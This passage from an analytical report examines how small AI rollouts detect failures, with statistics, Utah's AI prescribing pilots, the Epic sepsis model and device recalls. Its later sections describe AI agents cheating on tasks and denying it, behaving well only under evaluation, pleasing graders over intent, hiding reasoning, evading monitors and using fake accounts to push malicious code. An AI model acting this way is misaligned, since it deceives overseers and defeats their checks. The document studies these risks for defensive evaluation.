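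Neither model predicts a late rush, although the best path in Acemoglu and Lensman's model looks like one. At the lower growth rate, adoption goes from 3% to 78% of sectors in 20 years after a long period of almost none. A sudden increase therefore does not prove that an organisation waited badly. That depends on whether it gathered evidence while waiting, and whether that evidence would have revealed a harmful system. Under either model, an agent that behaves well until it has more power could go undetected through a quiet period.

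Both models assume that a technology harms nobody until someone adopts it, so neither tests the upstream view. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit that assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers the question within an AI company, where danger comes both from operating a model and from moving to a stronger one. Unless safety research reduces these dangers, slower development adds months of danger from operating models and doesn't change the danger from each advance.

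In Gan's numerical scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company develops AI at full speed. It falls to 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development while still giving safety any spare capacity. The 8% figure assumes a minimum level of productivity in safety research, which nobody has measured. Under this plan, customers would also lose about 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. A bank that postpones its invoice agent doesn't cause any of this safety research.

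## What a limited rollout can detect

Gans's example assumes a certain chance that early use exposes a flaw. That chance can be calculated for ordinary failures, which happen at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

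(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The last step uses ln(0.05) ≈ −3, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more failures. Since 3/n is an upper limit, the true rate could be much lower or even zero.

| Uses without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
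|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

In October 2026, for example, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne, at a starting price of $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients upload photos of their face and answer questions about their health. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

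In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews all of them afterwards. In the third, the physician reviews only a weekly sample. Reports differ on when the second stage ends. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) says it covers the first 500 prescriptions, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says it covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600 patients.

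If the AI made no mistakes with 500 patients, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60,000 failures in 10 million uses. With 600 patients, the upper limit would be 50,000 failures. A rarer fault would probably go undetected. If the AI failed once in 1,000 uses, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no failures among 500 patients, but 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

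How much this matters depends on how severe the harm could be. The wrong acne cream may irritate a patient's skin and waste a month, so Utah chose a fairly low-risk place to start. The same clean record would be much less reassuring for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

### What counts as a failure

The calculation depends on an accurate count of failures. In the first stage, a physician who spots a bad prescription corrects it before the patient gets it, so the state would learn little from counting harmed patients. It should count the AI's original mistakes, just as the bank should count the recommendations its clerks refused.

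Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. A 4% disagreement rate would mean 20 disagreements among 500 patients. Some would be harmless, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams, but someone would have to decide which were failures. A single failure in 500 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

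Reviewers also miss some failures. If they notice only half, 500 clean reviews count as only 250, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 1.2%. A physician who sees the same photographs as the AI can tell that it chose the wrong cream for the acne they show, but she can't see a rash that appears two weeks later. The company's weekly check-ins with patients might reveal the rash.

In the third stage, evidence accumulates more slowly than prescriptions do. If physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions and the AI gets one in 1,000 wrong, it will on average have issued 10,000 prescriptions, ten of them wrong, before a reviewer sees the first mistake.

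The limit also applies only to patients like those in the pilot, adults with mild or moderate acne. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL he hopes to include patients from the age of 13, and that the company is exploring birth control. Neither group would resemble the first 500 patients. Fadul also said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. That many cases without an error would lower the limit to 0.03%, but only if the cases resembled Utah's patients and the company knew the right answer to each.

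Finally, a regulator may want to know whether the AI is better than a doctor, since doctors make mistakes too. This takes far more patients than the pilot's first two stages include. To distinguish reliably between a 1% and a 2% failure rate, researchers would need about 2,300 patients treated by the AI and another 2,300 treated by doctors. (That gives them an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.)

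### Nine months of prescription renewals

Utah has run another pilot since January 2026, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure and diabetes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. About 10% of later renewals are checked at random, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore.

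Reviewing each group separately is sensible, because an AI that is good at renewing asthma inhalers may be bad at renewing heart drugs. For each group, 250 clean requests would give an upper limit of 1.2%, and all 1,250 would lower it to 0.24%. But collecting enough evidence for each group takes longer. Patients made only 2,317 requests between January and September. If these had been split equally among ten groups, none would have reached 250.

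The AI completed fewer than 600 of the requests. If it passed the harder ones to physicians, as its rules require, the completed renewals are a record of the easier cases. Referring the harder cases is a good way to protect patients during a pilot, but the company can't then use the record to argue for a looser referral rule.

Doctronic's own results look better than those of outside reviewers. In January, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The company has since reported 97% agreement and no adverse events in its pilot. The state then asked ten volunteer clinicians to review renewals, and in 13 cases both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Those cases would be just over 2% of the renewals reviewed if the volunteers reviewed 600, and a larger share if they reviewed fewer.

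Both accounts can be accurate. If the AI renews a patient's thyroid drug without a recent blood test, the renewal is a mistake even if the patient takes the drug safely for months. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, who found nothing in the public materials showing that the AI has access to laboratory results. If it doesn't, it can't identify which patients to refer. A count of adverse events would find the patients whose illness was traced to a renewal, but a review of the decisions could find the other mistaken renewals too.

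### When all the copies fail together

The rule of three assumes each use is an independent test, which is often wrong for AI because every user may depend on the same model.

Repeated uses by one person are the simplest case. Suppose 50 patients each get ten acne prescriptions. If the AI mistakes one patient's rosacea for acne, it will probably make the same mistake on her next visit. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of uses per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 500 prescriptions count as about 91 independent ones, and finding no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3.3% instead of 0.6%.

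A fault can also affect everyone at once. For example, if a phone company changes how its cameras process skin tones, the AI could begin to misread every new photograph. In a month when nothing changes, the state learns nothing about this risk from a pilot, whether it has 500 patients or 500,000. Detecting this kind of fault depends on how many changes the system has been through. After twelve months without a bad change, the upper limit on the chance of one is about 22% a month, so Utah's one-year pilot can't rule out a fault that would be expected every five months.

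Correlation also changes when harm occurs. Independent failures at a rate of 0.6% would cause close to 60,000 failures in 10 million uses, with a standard deviation of only about 240. A shared fault that makes every use fail in 0.6% of months would have the same average but cause no failures in most years. When it did occur, thousands of patients would need help in the same month, and doctors who no longer handled routine acne might struggle to see them.

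When every copy of a system has the same fault, one careful user can find it for all the others, and the supplier may be able to fix every copy with one update. Suppliers can also release each update to a few users first, so that every change gets its own limited rollout. But someone still has to notice when an update goes wrong, and many British financial firms reported no ongoing monitoring of their AI.

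### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented failure of this kind in medicine was a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released the model in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it, and its failure had nothing to do with small numbers.

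Researchers assess such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, three years after the release, Andrew Wong and other researchers published a test of the model on patients at the University of Michigan, where its AUROC was 0.63. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

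Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, from slightly worse than guessing to good. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) ran one of these tests at two county emergency departments and reported it in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

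One likely reason for the gap between Epic's results and the hospitals' is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. At 2:15, the model processes the order and raises the patient's score. At 4:00, the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. This counts as nearly two hours' warning, but the score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis. Data from more patients of the same kind would have made Epic's figure more precise but no less misleading.

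In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name this input as a possible cause of the first model's poor results. They also suggest that Epic had compared the model's predictions with nonclinical labels, and that the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

Daily use had not exposed the problem. If the model gives no alert for a patient who then becomes very ill, the case looks to staff like many they saw before they had the model. To find the fault, someone had to go back through the records and compare every score with what happened next.

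In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. They found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. To check whether the model was still relying on doctors' decisions, they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

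The new model still raises many false alarms. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the hospital. To find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The cutoff score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied the cutoff of a successful early adopter could miss many of its own sepsis cases.

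Even this study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests and given antibiotics. It therefore left out anyone whose sepsis nobody recognised, and those are the patients a warning system could help most.

Regulated organisations do not always test tools before adopting them. Hospitals face strict rules and heavy liability, yet hundreds of them installed the first model before outsiders had shown how well it worked. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them on their own patients.

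### Recalls of AI medical devices

Some medical AI does go through a regulator first. The FDA clears most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not have to test the device on patients in advance, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

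One study covered 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of these, or about 6%, had 182 recalls between them. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the study's lead author, Tinglong Dai, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

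The early recalls suggest that many faults appear soon after a device goes on sale, which supports watching the first year closely. However, the 43% figure probably overstates how early faults appear, because a device authorised in early 2024 had time for an early recall before the study but not for a late one.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) reached a similar conclusion about clinical evidence in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 903 devices. Missing information about clinical studies was associated with a higher chance of recall. Problems with how people used the device were also associated with recall, at roughly three times the rate, although the uncertainty ranged from no increase to nearly eleven times. Testing the software alone would miss these problems.

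Neither study proves that clinical trials prevent recalls. Companies that run trials may also be more careful in other ways. And a recall requires someone to notice a fault, so popular devices may have more recalls because more people use them. Consistent with this, the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that publicly traded companies, which tend to be large, accounted for more than 90% of recalls and 98.7% of recalled units. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in the study by Lee and colleagues.

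### Whether other organisations hear of a failure

Through a product recall, every customer learns of a fault that perhaps only one of them found. Most of the AI that banks and public services use has no recall system, so late adopters depend on incident reports to learn from others.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell the national authority when a system leads to a serious incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The invoice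 agent would probably never be covered, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but individual doctors generally do not. Finance has no close equivalent for AI. American banks must tell their regulator about a major computer-security incident within 36 hours, and the EU requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Both rules suit outages and cyberattacks much better than a lending model that wrongly rejects applicants without anyone noticing.

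All these duties begin only after someone recognises a failure, and the medical cases suggest that many failures go unrecognised. Hospitals used the first Epic model for years before outsiders measured what it missed. In Utah, the renewals had produced no reported adverse events, but a separate review raised the 13 safety concerns about them. A report may also arrive late, as OpenAI's did after the Medicare breach.

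A large problem can produce few reports if cases go unreported at each step. Suppose the acne AI makes 60,000 mistakes in 10 million uses, a fifth of the affected patients complain to the company, and one complaint in 50 reaches the state. The state would receive 240 reports and might infer a failure rate of about one in 42,000 uses, when the true rate is about one in 167.

Publishing a failure also doesn't ensure that other users act on it. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used its original sepsis model, four years after the Michigan results and three years after the release of a better version. Some of those organisations may have tested the old model and found that it worked for them. But a hospital without the staff to validate a model or the money to replace it could easily have read about the failure and left the software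 running. Australian officials likewise ignored warnings about Robodebt.

### Schemes built to learn from early use

Some regulators now supervise early use to learn from it. Utah's pilots, for example, are part of a programme in which the state temporarily waives certain rules for one company in exchange for data. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the renewal pilot as a controlled test that the state can modify or cancel.

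The state wrote that letter after 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It refused, saying physicians were still approving every renewal. That was a fair answer then, because the physicians protected patients while the AI's mistakes were still being recorded. It would be weaker once the AI could issue renewals on its own. The state also has little outside help, because the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

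Utah has published a good deal about the renewal pilot, including its agreement with Doctronic and a progress report after about three months. According to the progress report, published on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which physicians disagreed with its AI and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

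According to the same report, outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. Ordinary patients might never have triggered these, however many took part. Deliberate testing is a valuable addition to any small rollout because it doesn't depend on rare events happening by chance.

At the launch, TechBuzz News (2026) reported that Utah would share its findings publicly. But the figures for January to September, including the number of renewals the AI completed, came out in October because journalists had obtained the company's data. Most of that data comes from the company whose product is on trial. Utah seems to be addressing this weakness. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state was bringing in outside evaluators along with its new pilots.

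The state's contract for the acne pilot is also stricter about liability than the terms patients accept in the renewal pilot. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require patients to settle disputes individually through arbitration, according to researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms to limit its liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output. This clause should help the state learn about injuries, because patients who can claim compensation have more reason to report them.

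Britain has two comparable schemes. In the FCA's AI Live Testing, financial firms try out AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support. In the AI Airlock, the medicines regulator (the MHRA) works with companies to find out how to test AI medical devices. The FCA's early publications were mainly about how live testing would work and which firms had joined. The MHRA has published findings from its first few products, on problems such as how to detect text that a model has invented. Utah's disclosures include more about how one system performed with real patients.

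Utah's figures would help another hospital or bank decide whether to buy that particular AI, at least until the company updates the model. A method for detecting invented text could help it test any AI it buys, even after an update. But none of the three schemes is large enough to measure rare failures. If ten banks in a live test each let an agent pay 300 invoices without a mistake, the combined upper limit on the error rate would be 0.1%. A bank that pays 4,000 invoices a month could still expect up to four wrong payments.

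## Whether misalignment shows in limited, supervised use

The rule of three assumes that an error is as likely during a pilot as afterwards, but a misaligned agent may behave differently when it isn't being checked. Clerks will notice within days if the invoice agent splits every bill above £10,000 to avoid the second signature. But if it splits bills only when no clerk will look at the payment, the habit can't be detected from a record of 50,000 clean recommendations, because a clerk looked at every one.

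### Open and conditional faults

An open fault appears in every kind of use, including supervised use, while a conditional fault appears only in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, makes a similar distinction between "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. A reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains that the case is weaker for context-dependent misalignment because it occurs more rarely, which increases the uncertainty.

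A system that fails only under certain conditions isn't necessarily misaligned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease. Testers can expose this fault by trying the classifier at another hospital, since it can't detect that it is being tested.

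A capable language model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testing can hide its misalignment, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

### What a clean pilot changes

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 70% chance that its agent is sound, a 20% chance that it has an open fault and a 10% chance that it has a conditional one. A pilot would expose an open fault 95% of the time and a conditional fault 5% of the time, and a sound agent always passes. The bank runs the pilot and finds nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply each starting probability by the chance of the pilot finding nothing in that case, then divide each product by their sum, 80.5%.

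| The agent is | Before the pilot | Chance of a clean pilot | Product | After a clean pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 100% | 70% | 87% |
| Openly faulty | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Conditionally faulty | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 12% |

The chance of any fault has fallen from 30% to 13%, so the bank has learned a lot. But the chance of a conditional fault has risen slightly, and conditional faults now make up nine-tenths of the remaining risk, up from a third.

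A clean pilot can raise the expected loss from going ahead. Suppose an agent with authority to pay would cost the bank £100,000 if it had an open fault, which staff would soon notice, and £2 million if it had a conditional one. The expected loss is £220,000 before the pilot and about £237,000 after a clean result. With these probabilities, a clean result raises the expected loss whenever a conditional fault costs more than about ten times as much as an open one. The pilot is still worth running because the bank can reject the agent in the 19.5% of cases where it exposes a fault, which lowers the average loss across all cases to £191,000.

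The bank could reduce the remaining risk with a different kind of test. If that test had a 60% chance of exposing a conditional fault, passing it would cut the chance of such a fault from 12% to about 5%. The bank would need about 18 more ordinary pilots for the same reduction, even if each had an independent 5% chance of exposing the fault. If the condition that triggers the fault never arises in ordinary pilots, running more of them would not reduce the risk.

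All these probabilities are invented. The value of a real pilot depends on how many misaligned systems have open faults, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Misbehaviour that shows early

Much misbehaviour is easy to observe. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent fools the scoring system or crosses a boundary instead of doing the job properly. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

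OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), two of Anthropic's Claude models cheated in 4.1% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. A buyer could detect differences this large with a small trial. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of invoices, the lowest of these rates, clerks who could recognise cheating would have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once in 500 invoices (1 − 0.992^500). But ordinary invoices probably offer fewer temptations to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the rates might be much lower at a bank.

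These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that unsafe systems will fail early tests. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the view that such cheating is a warning about how a model will behave when the stakes are higher. InternetUA also cites an Anthropic study from August, which found that models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misaligned behaviour. A bank should therefore be wary of a model that cheats on small tasks. But passing those tasks doesn't show that a model is safe, and a bank whose pilot found no problems needs evidence about models that pass.

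In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, checked five models for cheating on cyber security tasks. It counted as cheating any action that went outside the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases.

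The models' denials matter for a bank because a clerk might ask the agent whether it followed the signature rule, but the logs are a better source. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25. However, the list would probably miss an agent that did erase the evidence.

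Somebody also has to read the logs to notice misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the first scan had left out some relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Few banks could search on that scale, though a bank running a single pilot would have far less to read.

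Part of the argument in Anthropic's risk report is that a misaligned model would probably attempt something harmful more than once, and that monitors would then catch at least one attempt. If monitors catch one attempt in five, the chance that they catch at least one of ten attempts is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). That figure assumes that the chance of catching each attempt doesn't depend on whether the others were caught. If all ten exploit the same blind spot, the monitors may miss them all.

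### Models that learn to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied one way a model could pass every test and still be misaligned. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developer intends, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act identically, so nobody can tell them apart by watching what they do.

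To separate the two, the researchers varied what the model was taught about the grader. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

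| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mostly when it believed that honesty would score well. A tester who saw only the 9% would have thought it fairly trustworthy. A similar trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the grader's supposed preferences concerned trivial matters such as the style of quotation marks. The strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

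The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how often a released model would break such a promise. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would remove the problem. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns a high score, so training can't penalise its reasons.

During the bank's pilot, the clerk who approves each payment plays much the same role as the grader. An agent that tries to satisfy the clerk will make the same recommendations as one that tries to pay suppliers correctly, as long as the clerk checks them carefully. Their recommendations may start to differ when the bank stops checking every payment, which is also when mistakes start to cost money.

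### Models that suspect a test

How much a test reveals also depends on whether the model recognises it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result.

When a model raises the possibility of a test in about 96% of cases, the results are hard to interpret because testers have very few unsuspecting cases for comparison. Out of 1,000 cases, only about 40 would contain no mention of a possible test. If the model misbehaved in 2% of such cases, testers would still have a 45% chance of seeing no misbehavior in any of the 40 (0.98^40). The model might also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

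Researchers already disagree about one such case. AISI asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

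Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training has improved or because they detect more often that they are being tested. In the first case, a bank that buys a newer model would benefit from the improvement, but in the second it might get an agent that behaves well mainly during evaluations.

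A model can also mistake real use for a test, and this may make its behaviour worse. In the four break-ins that Anthropic assessed, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes it is attacking imaginary companies has less reason to hold back. An invoice agent could similarly mistake an odd-looking but genuine bill for a test.

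### Reasoning that reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help people find a conditional fault before it does any harm. If the invoice agent proposes two payments of £9,000, someone who sees only the payments may assume that the supplier sent two bills, but would know otherwise after reading "split to stay under the limit" in the agent's reasoning. A second AI model now commonly reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

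In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to monitor. AISI has since tracked this in its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

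Developers can weaken this evidence by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

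A vendor could cause this by accident. Suppose a bank clerk reports the note about staying under the limit, and the vendor responds by training the agent until it stops writing such notes. The next pilot would look cleaner, but the agent might still be splitting bills. The vendor would need to check the payments themselves to find out.

### What a bank's pilot could add

These results come from AI companies, a security startup, research groups and a government testing body, not from banks, drug companies or public agencies that use AI in their own work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where agents may work, but most of the tests involved coding or hacking, often with some safeguards switched off. A model that cheats in a hacking exercise may behave well when handling invoices, or it may be misaligned in ways that only accounting work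 would reveal.

An agent in a bank's pilot has less reason to suspect that it is being evaluated than one in a laboratory test, because it handles real invoices, with genuine suppliers, misspelt addresses and last month's correspondence. This is a good argument for the buffer view, since a slow rollout gives the bank time to observe the agent in conditions that are hard to imitate in a laboratory.

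However, even with realistic invoices, the agent can still tell that a clerk approves every payment. To learn how the agent behaves without that check, the bank has to remove it while keeping the risk small. It could let the agent pay 300 large bills without prior approval, delay settlement by a few days and have staff review every payment before the money leaves. If the agent split 2% of the bills it thought nobody would check, the chance that none of the 300 was split would be only 0.2% (0.98^300). The second stage of Utah's acne pilot is similar, because a physician reviews each prescription only after the AI has issued it.

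A test that reviews the agent's work later is effective only if the agent doesn't expect the review. It also can't reproduce every condition that might matter. An agent that behaves well with 300 bills might behave differently with control of the bank's whole payments system, and the bank can't safely give it that control just to find out.

### How long the evidence lasts

Even good evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. According to the LessWrong summary, Anthropic's case for the safety of its newest models rests partly on having trained older models in similar ways and seen no severe pervasive misalignment in them. The argument also depends on Anthropic's belief that its models are unlikely to be good at evading its oversight, since otherwise not seeing misalignment would mean little. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes,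 and that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in August, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

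How long a low rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. Suppose the invoice agent has never got round the signature rule because it can't work out how the rule operates. Its clean record is accurate, but it stops being a guide to the agent's behaviour once the vendor installs a model that can work this out. If the agent understands the rule and follows it anyway, the record is more likely to hold for a successor trained in the same way. The clerks can't tell the two cases apart from the payments they see, which are the same in both.

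It is also hard to know when a model has become too capable for this kind of reassurance. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

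METR published those two assessments 12 weeks apart, so a six-month validation could begin with one model and end after the developer had replaced it twice. The replacement may behave worse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model carried out such attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. About two months later, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test. The two tests measure different things, but a buyer can't assume that each new version will behave like the last.

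The Bayesian example shows how quickly a clean pilot can lose its value. After the pilot, the bank's probabilities were 87% for a sound agent, 1% for an open fault and 12% for a conditional one. Suppose the vendor replaces the model, and there is a 50% chance that the new one has the same status as the old. Otherwise, the original probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% apply again. The chance of an open fault rises from 1% to about 11%, and after a second replacement it reaches 15%. Repeating the pilot after the first replacement would bring the chance of an open fault back to about 1%, but the chance of a conditional fault would still be about 12%.

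## Whether adoption stays gradual or comes in a rush

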